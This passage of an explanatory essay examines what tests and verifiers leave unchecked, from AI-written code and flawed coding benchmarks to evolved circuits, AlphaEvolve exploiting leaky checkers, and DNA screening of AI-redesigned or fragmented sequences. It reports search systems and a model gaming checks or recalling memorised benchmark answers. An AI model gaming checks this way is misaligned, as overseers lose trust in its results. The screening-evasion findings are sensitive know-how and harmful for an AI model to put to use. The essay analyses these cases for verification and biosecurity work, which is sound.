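| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code (Compagna) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, September 2026 (Compagna) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

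The share of working code that is secure roughly doubled from Claude 4 Sonnet to Fable 5.1, but it is still below half on these tasks. The gap between working code and secure code, in percentage points, widened slightly, but the share matters more to someone deciding whether to accept code that passes its functional tests. The comparison is rough because Endor Labs excludes some tasks whose security tests it considers too strict and runs each agent only once per task.

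### Correct but slow

The sorting routine that tries every arrangement would pass any test with short lists. AI-written code is rarely that slow, but it tends to be slower than the best human code. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) cites measurements by Islam and colleagues on 298 programming puzzles that all 20 of their models had solved. The reference solutions took 74 milliseconds on average, and the models' averages ranged from 76 (DeepSeek-V3) to 148 (GPT-4 Turbo). *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of this research, reports a larger gap in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript.

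The reference solutions in these comparisons are fast. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) also cites a study in which models' solutions were faster than most human submissions to the same puzzle website. The tests may also be too easy to measure speed well. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* reports that the solutions benchmarks supply as examples of fast code often run barely faster than the ordinary reference. Small inputs can hide a large difference in speed. For example, comparing every pair in a list takes 190 comparisons for 20 items, but about 500 billion for a million items.

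Agents can do better on a property if they measure it. *Merged, Not Measured* describes an experiment on 81 performance bugs in which an agent's success rate rose from 3% to 20% when the researchers had it time its own fixes. Most of these figures come from models that are well out of date.

### Code that maintainers would turn down

Tests leave out some requirements, such as readable code that follows the project's conventions. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study of how often such requirements matter. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, in which an agent succeeds if its change passes hidden tests from the project.

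METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 changes by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the human-written changes that had originally solved the problems, and approved only 68% of those, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR treated these rejections as noise in human review and divided the AI models' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved scored 50%.

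Even after this correction, the share of changes the maintainers approved was about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of their objections concerned style or verbosity. More serious ones were that the change broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly more of its changes, because many of the additional passing changes were badly written.

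METR does not regard this as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise the change after hearing the objections. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. The study found weak evidence that approval was improving more slowly than test scores, but the result depended on which models METR included.

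### Tests that reject correct code

A test suite can also be stricter than the request. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests come from a change that a human made to the code, and some of them require details of that change that the problem description doesn't mention. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The faulty problems they found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

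In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem was to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail before any test ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One of these problems came from a change to a mathematical library that fixed three bugs. The tests covered all three, though the description mentioned only one.

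A model can pass tests that require details missing from the task description if it has memorized the original change. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included a statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

METR found less of this problem. Its maintainers reviewed AI changes that failed the tests on 27 problems, and would have accepted a change on only one. The two results are compatible, because a test that rejects some correct solutions may still have correctly rejected the changes METR's agents wrote. METR's sample was also small.

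OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro to developers but retracted this in July 2026 after auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Many of the faults are overly strict tests, but the audit also found tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. Human reviewers listed thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but thin tests raise scores rather than lower them.

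SusVibes's security tests had similar problems. Five engineers judged that 6.5% of the tests checked for details of the original repair rather than for security, and that another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. Zhao and colleagues rewrote tests and dropped tasks, cutting the benchmark from 200 tasks to 186. Without these changes, the benchmark would have counted some secure solutions as insecure.

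### Can people write the missing tests?

Writing more tests can fix many of these omissions, but only for flaws that people already know about. SusVibes has a security test for each of its tasks, and any developer could add a test for an expired cookie. Proofs could replace the tests and cover every input, though again only for properties that somebody has stated.

The developer still has to know which tests a feature needs, so researchers have tried to teach agents to work this out. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 35B, a fairly small model, to infer security requirements from an ordinary request, write tests that distinguish a vulnerable program from a secure one, and write secure features. They then tested it on 78 SusVibes tasks involving categories of weakness absent from its training.

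The best version of the trained model produced secure, working code for 19.2% of these tasks, up from 7.7%. It produced working code, secure or not, for 38.5%, up from 20.5%. The secure share of the working code therefore rose from about 38% to 50%, but more than half of the gain in secure, working code came from the model getting more features to work. On 140 tasks from another benchmark, secure solutions rose from 10.7% to 17.9%.

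This is evidence that security training carries over to other flaws, but "absent" here means only that the category's exact number in a public catalogue of weaknesses didn't appear in the training data. Some absent categories are similar to ones the training covered. Wang and colleagues note that unsafe file uploads resemble a weakness in how programs handle file paths, which their training hints described in detail.

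Undiscovered flaws are harder to score an agent on, because writing a test for a flaw requires knowing about it. Every SusVibes security test was written after someone had found the vulnerability it checks for. Before the Hertzbleed attack in 2022, a developer working from published timing attacks would have had little reason to test whether a processor's clock speed depended on a secret.

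## What does a creative search find in the gaps of its score?

Developers can write a test for any flaw that people have met before. But a search that generates thousands of candidates and keeps the high scorers can also find solutions that nobody has seen, and some of them score well for reasons that nobody intended. Sometimes the search finds an artifact that the checker wrongly accepts as meeting the specification. In other cases the artifact does meet the specification, but in a way the specification's designers didn't foresee, and it has properties they never asked for.

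### Thompson's tone detector

The best-known example of an unforeseen route is a circuit described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). Instead of designing the circuit, Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip whose logic cells and connections can be rewired in software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

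This would be easy with a clock to time the tones against, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and allowed only a 10 × 10 corner of its cells. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits determined what the 100 cells did and how they were connected. The algorithm began with 50 random strings and loaded each onto the real chip. It played ten half-second bursts of sound in random order, five of each tone, and measured the average output voltage. The score was essentially

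```
| average output for 1 kHz − average output for 10 kHz |
```

The algorithm copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and produced the other 49 by recombining and mutating good ones.

Thompson had to correct this score before it worked. His measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a useless circuit that connected its input straight to its output received a small positive score, and the search got stuck there. He added two constants that reduced the score of such circuits to zero.

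Because the score used an absolute value, it also left open which tone should give the high voltage. At generation 1,400 the best circuit's output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 2,800 it was low for that tone and high for the other. Either arrangement suited Thompson's purposes. The last visible errors disappeared at around generation 4,100, after two or three weeks of running.

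To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of randomly chosen cells at 0 or 1 and kept each change that made no difference. Only 32 cells were necessary. Several of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later tests showed that these cells lie beside signal paths whose delays are critical.

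The timing mechanism remains partly unexplained. While the input is high, the circuit settles within about 20 nanoseconds and then shows no activity that anyone has detected. When the input falls, the output takes the right value within 200 nanoseconds, so something in the chip must store how long the input was high. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced this behavior.

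None of this is a fault in the scoring. The circuit did what the score demanded, but its success depended on conditions that the score left out:

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 31°C, as during evolution | Steady 0 volts up to 1.6 kHz and steady 5 volts from 4.5 kHz |
| 43.0°C, with a light bulb near the chip | The output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for brief moments |
| 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open | The output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for brief moments |
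| Another region of the same chip | The score fell by about 7% |
| Another chip of the same model | Performance was worse |

Thompson noted that the circuit worked over the whole 10-degree range that the population had been exposed to, and thought it unreasonable to expect more. When he moved the population to the new region, another of its 50 circuits was already within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

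The chip Thompson used has been discontinued, but *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports evolving a tone detector on a current one. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used the same kind of chip to evolve a circuit that had to produce a chosen number of pulses per second. They counted a pulse whenever the voltage rose past 2 volts, and the score was 1 divided by the difference between the target and the number of pulses counted in one second.

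The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its output stayed high except for irregular dips, and the counter registered a pulse each time the voltage came back up. Over repeated measurements, its frequency missed the target by up to 100 pulses per second. The researchers suggest that a one-second test may be too short to enforce stability. Picking the best of many circuits by a single count also favours those that happened to be near the target during that second.

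### The oscillator that was a radio

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a 2002 experiment that falls between finding an unforeseen solution and fooling the checker. The aim was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Oscillators normally set their timing with capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches.

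Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only genuine oscillation, the search had nothing to improve on. He therefore added a reward for any output with a large amplitude, even noise:

```
score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)
```

Here a is the amplitude, f is the average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of those samples, and k is a constant. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when f equals the target. Below 60 Hz only the amplitude counted. Layzell chose that limit because mains electricity in Britain runs at 50 Hz, and he didn't want circuits to earn points by picking it up.

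Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the copper tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were stable enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling to earn the circuits a good score. Layzell had excluded the mains as an outside source of oscillation, but not these radio signals.

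Whether these circuits fooled the checker depends on which specification people meant them to meet. They met the formula to the extent that their scores show, but they failed to "oscillate steadily at 25 kHz". People clearly wanted an oscillator, and the formula was an unsound test for that.

The ten real oscillators reached their target but had surprising dependencies. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading such a circuit made it work again whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was attached, because current flowed to ground through the oscilloscope.

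Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the simulation's programmers decide which physical effects to include, and nobody would have included the computers across the room. Searching in simulation therefore prevents designs from depending on such effects, as do the ordinary rules of circuit design. It also rules out any useful solutions those effects make possible. The design still has to work once somebody builds it.

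### AlphaEvolve's loopholes

AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches take place entirely in software, but their checkers round numbers, sample functions and tolerate small errors. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up of a problem instead of solving it. Some faults were in the answers of cheap language models used in the set-up. Others were in what they call leaky verifiers, which were meant to enforce a condition over a whole range, such as a function never being negative, but checked it at only a limited number of points.

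Suppose a function f must satisfy f(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and the checker tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Consider

```
f(x) = −sin²(10πx)
```

At each tested point, 10πx is a whole multiple of π, whose sine is 0, so the checker computes f(x) = 0 at all eleven points and accepts. The function is negative everywhere else on the range. At x = 0.05, for example, the sine is 1 and f(x) is −1.

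A finer grid has the same weakness. Testing at every hundredth catches this function but accepts −sin²(100πx). A person is unlikely to choose either function by accident, but a search may well find one if negative values raise the score, because the functions that score highest are negative between the test points. Testing at random points would catch both functions, since a random point almost never lands exactly on a zero, but it could still miss a function with one very narrow dip below zero.

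A finite check can certify the condition for the whole range if it also uses a limit on how fast the function can change. Suppose the slope of f is never steeper than L, and the tested points are h apart. Every x is within h/2 of a tested point, so f(x) can be lower than the nearest tested value by at most L × h/2. If all the tested values are at least that large, f is never negative. The slope of −sin²(10πx) reaches 10π (about 31.4), so with points 0.1 apart the tested values would have to be at least 1.57. They are 0, so the checker rejects the function. However, somebody has to prove the limit on the slope, or the search will exploit an incorrect limit instead.

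The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried had a loophole of this sort. It asks for a function f that makes the smallest value of

```
∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx,   for t from 0 to 1
```

as large as possible compared with the square of the total area under |f|. The best known function gives a ratio of 0.37, and mathematicians have proved that no function can exceed 0.411. The researchers let AlphaEvolve suggest any function at all. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that took advantage of the numerical integration in the scoring code and received an impossibly high score.

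Numerical integration estimates an area from the function's height at selected points. If there are ten points, each representing a strip of width 0.1, then a function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has a true area of 0 but an estimated area of 1. On this problem, the error was easy to recognise because the score exceeded the proved upper bound. An inflated score below that bound, or on a problem with no known bound, could be mistaken for a discovery.

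The researchers say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. This repair works because it makes the finite calculation exact. The area under such a function is the sum of its heights multiplied by the step width. The integral above changes linearly with t between whole multiples of that width, so its smallest value always occurs at one of those multiples, and the checker can test them all.

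Answers that meet this restriction can still be irregular. On a related problem, where the best published function had scored about 0.889 out of a possible 1, AlphaEvolve found a step function with 50,000 parts that scored 0.961. The function is so irregular that the researchers had trouble plotting it. It is still a valid answer, because the checker computed its score correctly and the problem doesn't require a smooth function.

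### Tolerances and relabelling

Other loopholes come from accepting numbers that are only nearly equal. Terence Tao writes in his account of the project, *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the verification code. One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first checker accepted distances equal to within a small error, and the search placed many of the points in almost the same location. For example, if twelve points form three tight clusters of four, each point is practically the same distance from all four points in another cluster.

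The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor. A checker that examined the shape only at a list of moments would miss any collision with the wall between those moments. The researchers instead counted only the parts of the shape they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. The resulting score may underestimate the area that fits, but it can't overestimate it.

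A checker can safely tolerate a small error if a theorem guarantees that an exact solution lies nearby. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The score added up the overlaps between spheres, and rounding usually kept the total from being exactly zero. The researchers accepted any total below about 10^−20, because they could then prove that a nearby arrangement had no overlap. In this way they raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. In some domains, such as matrix multiplication, the checker can verify the answer exactly, without a tolerance.

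Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, describes a loophole created by how a problem is written down. One of his problems is to reconstruct a network from unlabeled copies, each missing one point. The checker has to store the network's points in some order. If it always presented the copies in that order, a program could read the answer from the order and score perfectly on the tests without being able to reconstruct anything.

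Bérczi therefore shuffled the labels at random several times and usually scored each program by its worst result, or something close to it. If a program fails on one shuffle in ten, its average score over 20 shuffles will still be around 90%, but there is an 88% chance that its worst score will reveal the failure.

He ran about ten experiments on each problem, lasting from a few hours to two days. Several shorter runs worked better than one long one because he could close loopholes between them. His advice to treat the checker as fixed mathematics applies within a run, because changing the checker changes what the experiment means. Between runs, the search tests the checker, if somebody looks at the winning solutions and recognises a cheat.

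### How selection changes the odds

Even with a sound checker, selection affects which artifacts people end up with. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, and 20 of them (2%) have a property that the specification doesn't name, such as working on only one chip. If candidates with the property pass 20% of the time and the others pass 1% of the time, then on average 4 candidates with the property pass and 9.8 without it. The property's share rises from 2% of all candidates to about 29% of the accepted ones.

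| Chance of passing with the property | Chance of passing without it | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 2% | 29% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |

An evolutionary search repeats the selection. If each new generation has the property in the same proportion as the accepted candidates that produced it, and the chances of passing stay the same, the share of accepted candidates with the property rises from 29% to 89% after a second round and 99% after a third. A property that was rare among the first candidates becomes nearly universal, although the score does not include it and the designers never mentioned it.

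In Thompson's experiment, which allowed 100 cells, no clock and no external parts, a circuit that followed the normal rules of digital design probably had little chance of telling the tones apart, while one that used the physical quirks of the chip had some. Nobody asked for a circuit that depended on those quirks, but the dependence came with the ability to do the task.

Selection can favour a property that doesn't improve the score. Thompson suggests that his circuit may not have used so few cells by chance. Each new string contained 2.7 mutations on average. If only 32 of the 100 cells matter, a new string has about a 42% chance of having no mutation in any of them, compared with 7% if all 100 matter. A circuit that relies on fewer cells therefore leaves more working descendants, even if it performs no better.

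The last row of the table shows the reverse, where selection removes the property. Thompson planned to do this by testing every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on its performance across all of these conditions. A circuit that depended on one chip would score badly on the others. He was not certain this would work, because nobody could test every combination of conditions, and passing on ten chips would only be evidence that a circuit would work on an eleventh.

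### When the designer is not a person

Engineers seldom test a human design on every chip, because they know how people design circuits. In Thompson's description, a designer splits the system into parts small enough to understand separately, restricts how the parts can interact, and then repeats this at a higher level. Digital designers also give every gate time to settle at 0 or 1 before anything uses its output, so small differences between chips don't matter. A human-designed circuit that works on one chip will therefore probably work on the next. As with Hoare's careful programmers, this confidence comes from experience with the designers rather than from the test.

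Because the evolutionary algorithm followed none of these habits, that experience doesn't carry over to its circuits. Whitley and colleagues loaded a simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and it ran on all of them at between 9.4 and 9.9 million cycles per second. Their evolved pulse circuit had reached the top score on its own chip, but when they loaded it onto three others, it gave no output on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped.

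Language models learned to write code from people, so one might expect their programs to be less alien than random strings of bits. Georgiev and colleagues give another reason for optimism, which is that AlphaEvolve searches among programs that generate objects rather than among the objects themselves. Elegant objects often have short programs, while countless ugly ones have none, so this search may favour simplicity and structure.

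In most of their experiments, though, the programs were search procedures, each with a fixed time to improve on the best object found so far. The winning programs were hard to interpret, and some of the objects were as irregular as the function with 50,000 steps. When the researchers wanted a program that worked for every size of a problem, they scored it on many sizes at once. In one such experiment, AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction and slightly improved on it with tricks that happen to work for small primes. A mathematician who publishes a formula normally has a reason to think it also holds for larger primes. A program can be selected for its average score on a list of primes without any such reason, so its success on the list is weaker evidence that it works for other primes.

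People can also gain experience with a new generator by checking a sample of its accepted artifacts for the property they care about. Whitley and colleagues tested one evolved circuit on three additional chips. This showed that evolved circuits don't always transfer between chips, but the sample is far too small to estimate how often they do.

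## Can a verifier tell whether a correct result is dangerous?

Whitley and colleagues could test their evolved circuit on three more chips because its output on a given chip can be measured. Danger is harder to test for because it often depends on who has the result and what they want to do with it. A thing is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* applies the term to synthetic DNA, which drives much of modern biotechnology but could also help someone cause harm.

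### Why the holder never enters the check

Suppose two people have identical copies of a file, and one of them means to do harm with it. Any verifier that checks the file against a specification has the same inputs in both cases, so it returns the same verdict, even though the expected harm differs.

This limit is stricter than the one on the sorting routine. If a sorting routine might copy data elsewhere, its buyer can add a line to the specification forbidding that, but no line about the file's contents can distinguish the two people. A stricter specification can reject artifacts that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but judging the others requires information about who holds them.

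A better score can even mean a greater hazard. Let s be how well an artifact works, from 0 to 1, and p the chance that its holder uses it for good. If it would do good worth B or harm worth H when it works perfectly, and both grow in proportion to s, then

```
expected value = s × (p × B − (1 − p) × H)
```

Suppose the possible harm is 20 times the possible good. The bracket is then negative when p is below 20/21, or about 95%, so every improvement in s makes the expected outcome worse, though the verifier reports it as progress. Real benefits and harms rarely grow in such fixed proportion, but either way, a search that maximises s does not take p into account.

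### A working exploit

A software exploit uses a flaw in another program to make it do something its owner forbids. To verify one, a tester runs it against a copy of the target on an isolated machine and looks for an effect that only a successful attack could have, such as revealing the contents of a protected test file. In most of the earlier cases, the problem was a property the specification left out. But an exploit's specification names the harmful ability itself, so a pass certifies that the attack works.

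Defenders need that certificate. A working exploit shows them that a reported flaw is real and how urgent it is. If the exploit fails when they rerun it after the repair, the repair blocks at least that attack. Attackers want the same certificate because an exploit that fails may only alert the victim.

The danger can also change without affecting the verdict. Once every user has installed the patch, the exploit threatens hardly anyone, but it still passes its test against the old version of the program.

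### The 2022 molecule study

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new drugs, was preparing a conference presentation on how others might misuse such technology. Its software generated molecules and scored them with predictive models, normally penalising predicted toxicity. For the presentation, researchers reversed the penalty so that molecules scored higher the more toxic they were predicted to be. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports that this produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof.

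Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes Fabio Urbina as saying of the run, "It wasn't any different from something we had done before." The software worked normally, searching for high scores, and only the people who set the score knew that the aim had changed.

Most of the 40,000 molecules were never made, and the toxicity of the new ones was only a score predicted by a model. A search that keeps the highest scores tends to select molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates. Turning a computer design into a usable substance would also take much more work. The study showed that the search needed few resources, but not how many of its results would have been as harmful as predicted.

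It also exposed a difficulty with trying to solve the problem by building a better detector of harm. The company needed a toxicity model to keep its drugs safe, but a more accurate model would have helped more in a search for toxic compounds as well as safe ones. A specification of what is hazardous is therefore dual-use too, and its owners may have to restrict access to it.

### Screening orders for DNA

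Companies that make DNA to order try to catch dangerous requests before shipping. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private companies took the first steps towards screening after researchers chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002. Suppliers' software compares each order with a list of known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The software is a second verifier, run after any check the customer made, and its specification is roughly "does not resemble anything on the list".

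Resemblance to a listed sequence is only a proxy for danger. A gene encodes a protein as a chain of amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Different chains can fold into similar shapes, so a screen that compares sequences can miss a protein that does the same thing as one on the list.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether this happens. They used openly available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and submitted the new sequences to four screening programs. Thousands passed. The researchers and the programs' developers then wrote patches, which suppliers deployed before the study appeared. On average, the patched programs still missed about 3% of the designs that looked most likely to keep their original function.

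The researchers used predicted shapes to judge which designs were likely to work and did not make the proteins, so the 3% are not known to be dangerous. A later laboratory study of harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a sequence enough to evade the repaired screens while keeping the protein working.

Much of the same team tested whether cutting a redesigned gene into short pieces would hide it from screening programs (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). They divided the genes for 5,505 proteins of concern, most of them redesigned, into about 700,000 overlapping fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides (DNA letters), and counted a protein as caught if a program flagged any of its fragments. Two of the four programs did about as well on fragments of roughly 50 nucleotides as on whole genes.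 Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

The study scores each program with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for guessing. The programs scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 at 50 nucleotides. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a program would score 0.5 if it classified 75% of each group correctly and 0.8 if it classified 90% correctly.

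The researchers used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four programs had already flagged when whole. The experiment therefore shows that cutting up a recognised design seldom hides it, but it didn't test designs that got past the screens whole. It also didn't test fragments split across separate orders, because all the fragments of a gene arrived in one order.

The less the fragments resembled natural proteins, the fewer the programs flagged, and Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to weaken as design tools improve. Programs that predict what a sequence does would be a more direct check, but none is ready for use. For very short pieces, the researchers think a reliable decision will probably need other evidence, such as the customer's other orders. A set of orders may be dangerous even if no single order shows it, just as secrecy depends on all of a program's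 runs.

### The rules in 2026

The United States tried to change the specification from resemblance to function before anyone had a verifier that could check function. Its health department's guidance already defined a sequence of concern as any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a regulated organism (ASPR, *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*). In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote on 2 October that suppliers would have to start screening sequences by function eleven days later, and that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

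On 5 November the White House replaced that framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy makes NIST responsible for the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm used to determine what belongs on it. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that make DNA must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

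NIST will also verify the screening programs by trying to defeat them itself. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers largely certified themselves, so this is an improvement. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

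The November policy still leaves out privately funded buyers, and bills to cover them are before both houses of Congress. 王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further objections from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a customer can split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new machines, not those already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. The policy applies only within the United States, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks access to the American market may persuade foreign suppliers to adopt similar checks.

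### Thresholds for AI models

AI companies cannot anticipate everything a model will be asked to produce, so they also assess the model as a whole. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give someone with basic training meaningful help creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if, among other things, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

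In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. People still have to judge how much help is too much, even when the tests give exact numbers.

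These thresholds describe what a model can do and don't identify who is asking. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang might send the same request for an exploit. A company can refuse both, which deprives the hospital of a useful test, or it can find out more about each requester and give them different access.

### Can anyone write hazard down as a list?

Each of these screens has a specification, and we can ask what it leaves unnamed in the same way as for a program:

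| Screen | What it checks | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence screening | Whether the order resembles a listed sequence | New sequences with the same function, orders placed elsewhere, the buyer's purpose |
| Function prediction | Whether the sequence is likely to do something harmful | Harm that needs several parts, errors in the prediction, the buyer's purpose |
| Customer check | Whether the buyer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use | A later change of mind, theft, a dishonest employee |
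| Model threshold | Whether a model can do certain dangerous things in tests | Who uses the model, and dangers that nobody put on the list |

A list is practical because a supplier can apply it to thousands of orders a day, a regulator can test whether the supplier did so, and an honest customer can know in advance what will cause trouble. A machine on a laboratory bench also needs a rule it can apply automatically. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that the list could cover function as well as resemblance. Only a small fraction of possible proteins do anything, and models can learn what those proteins have in common, so screening by function could begin with toxins and move on to more complicated causes of disease.

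Critics make two separate points about lists of dangerous sequences. First, *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that the lists are incomplete, because someone could in theory build a harmful construct without using any pathogen's sequence. Better lists and function prediction could reduce this gap. Second, even a complete list would not settle whether to ship an order, because a vaccine laboratory may need the same sequence an attacker wants. Lists also flag harmless sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that the 2024 framework let suppliers exempt sequences that met its definition but posed no known risk.

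Suppliers use the list to decide which orders to investigate. According to Gammack, when an order matches, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Suppliers also need this step because most matches will be harmless if dangerous orders are rare. If one order in 100,000 is dangerous, a screen that flags 97% of dangerous orders and 1% of harmless ones will flag about 10 dangerous orders and 10,000 harmless ones in every million. Rejecting every match would therefore turn away about 1,000 harmless orders for each dangerous one.

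Human judgement can miss threats too. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. Such a person would pass any check of identity and employer. Judgement also takes time, and Esvelt expects the new policy to add a great deal of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. A check that trusts established institutions will be harder for an honest newcomer to pass than for a dishonest insider.

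The American policy of July 2026 on high-risk research combines the two approaches. Jones Day (2026) reports that it defines two categories, one for dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful and another for international research of concern. The second category depends partly on circumstances. The director of the National Institutes of Health described it as research abroad "lacking appropriate oversight" (quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), so the same experiment could fall inside or outside it depending on who supervises the work.

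A list is enough for things that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands and that almost nobody needs. When many people need something for good reasons, somebody has to decide who may have it, and they can't decide that from the artifact alone.

### Results that need no guarding

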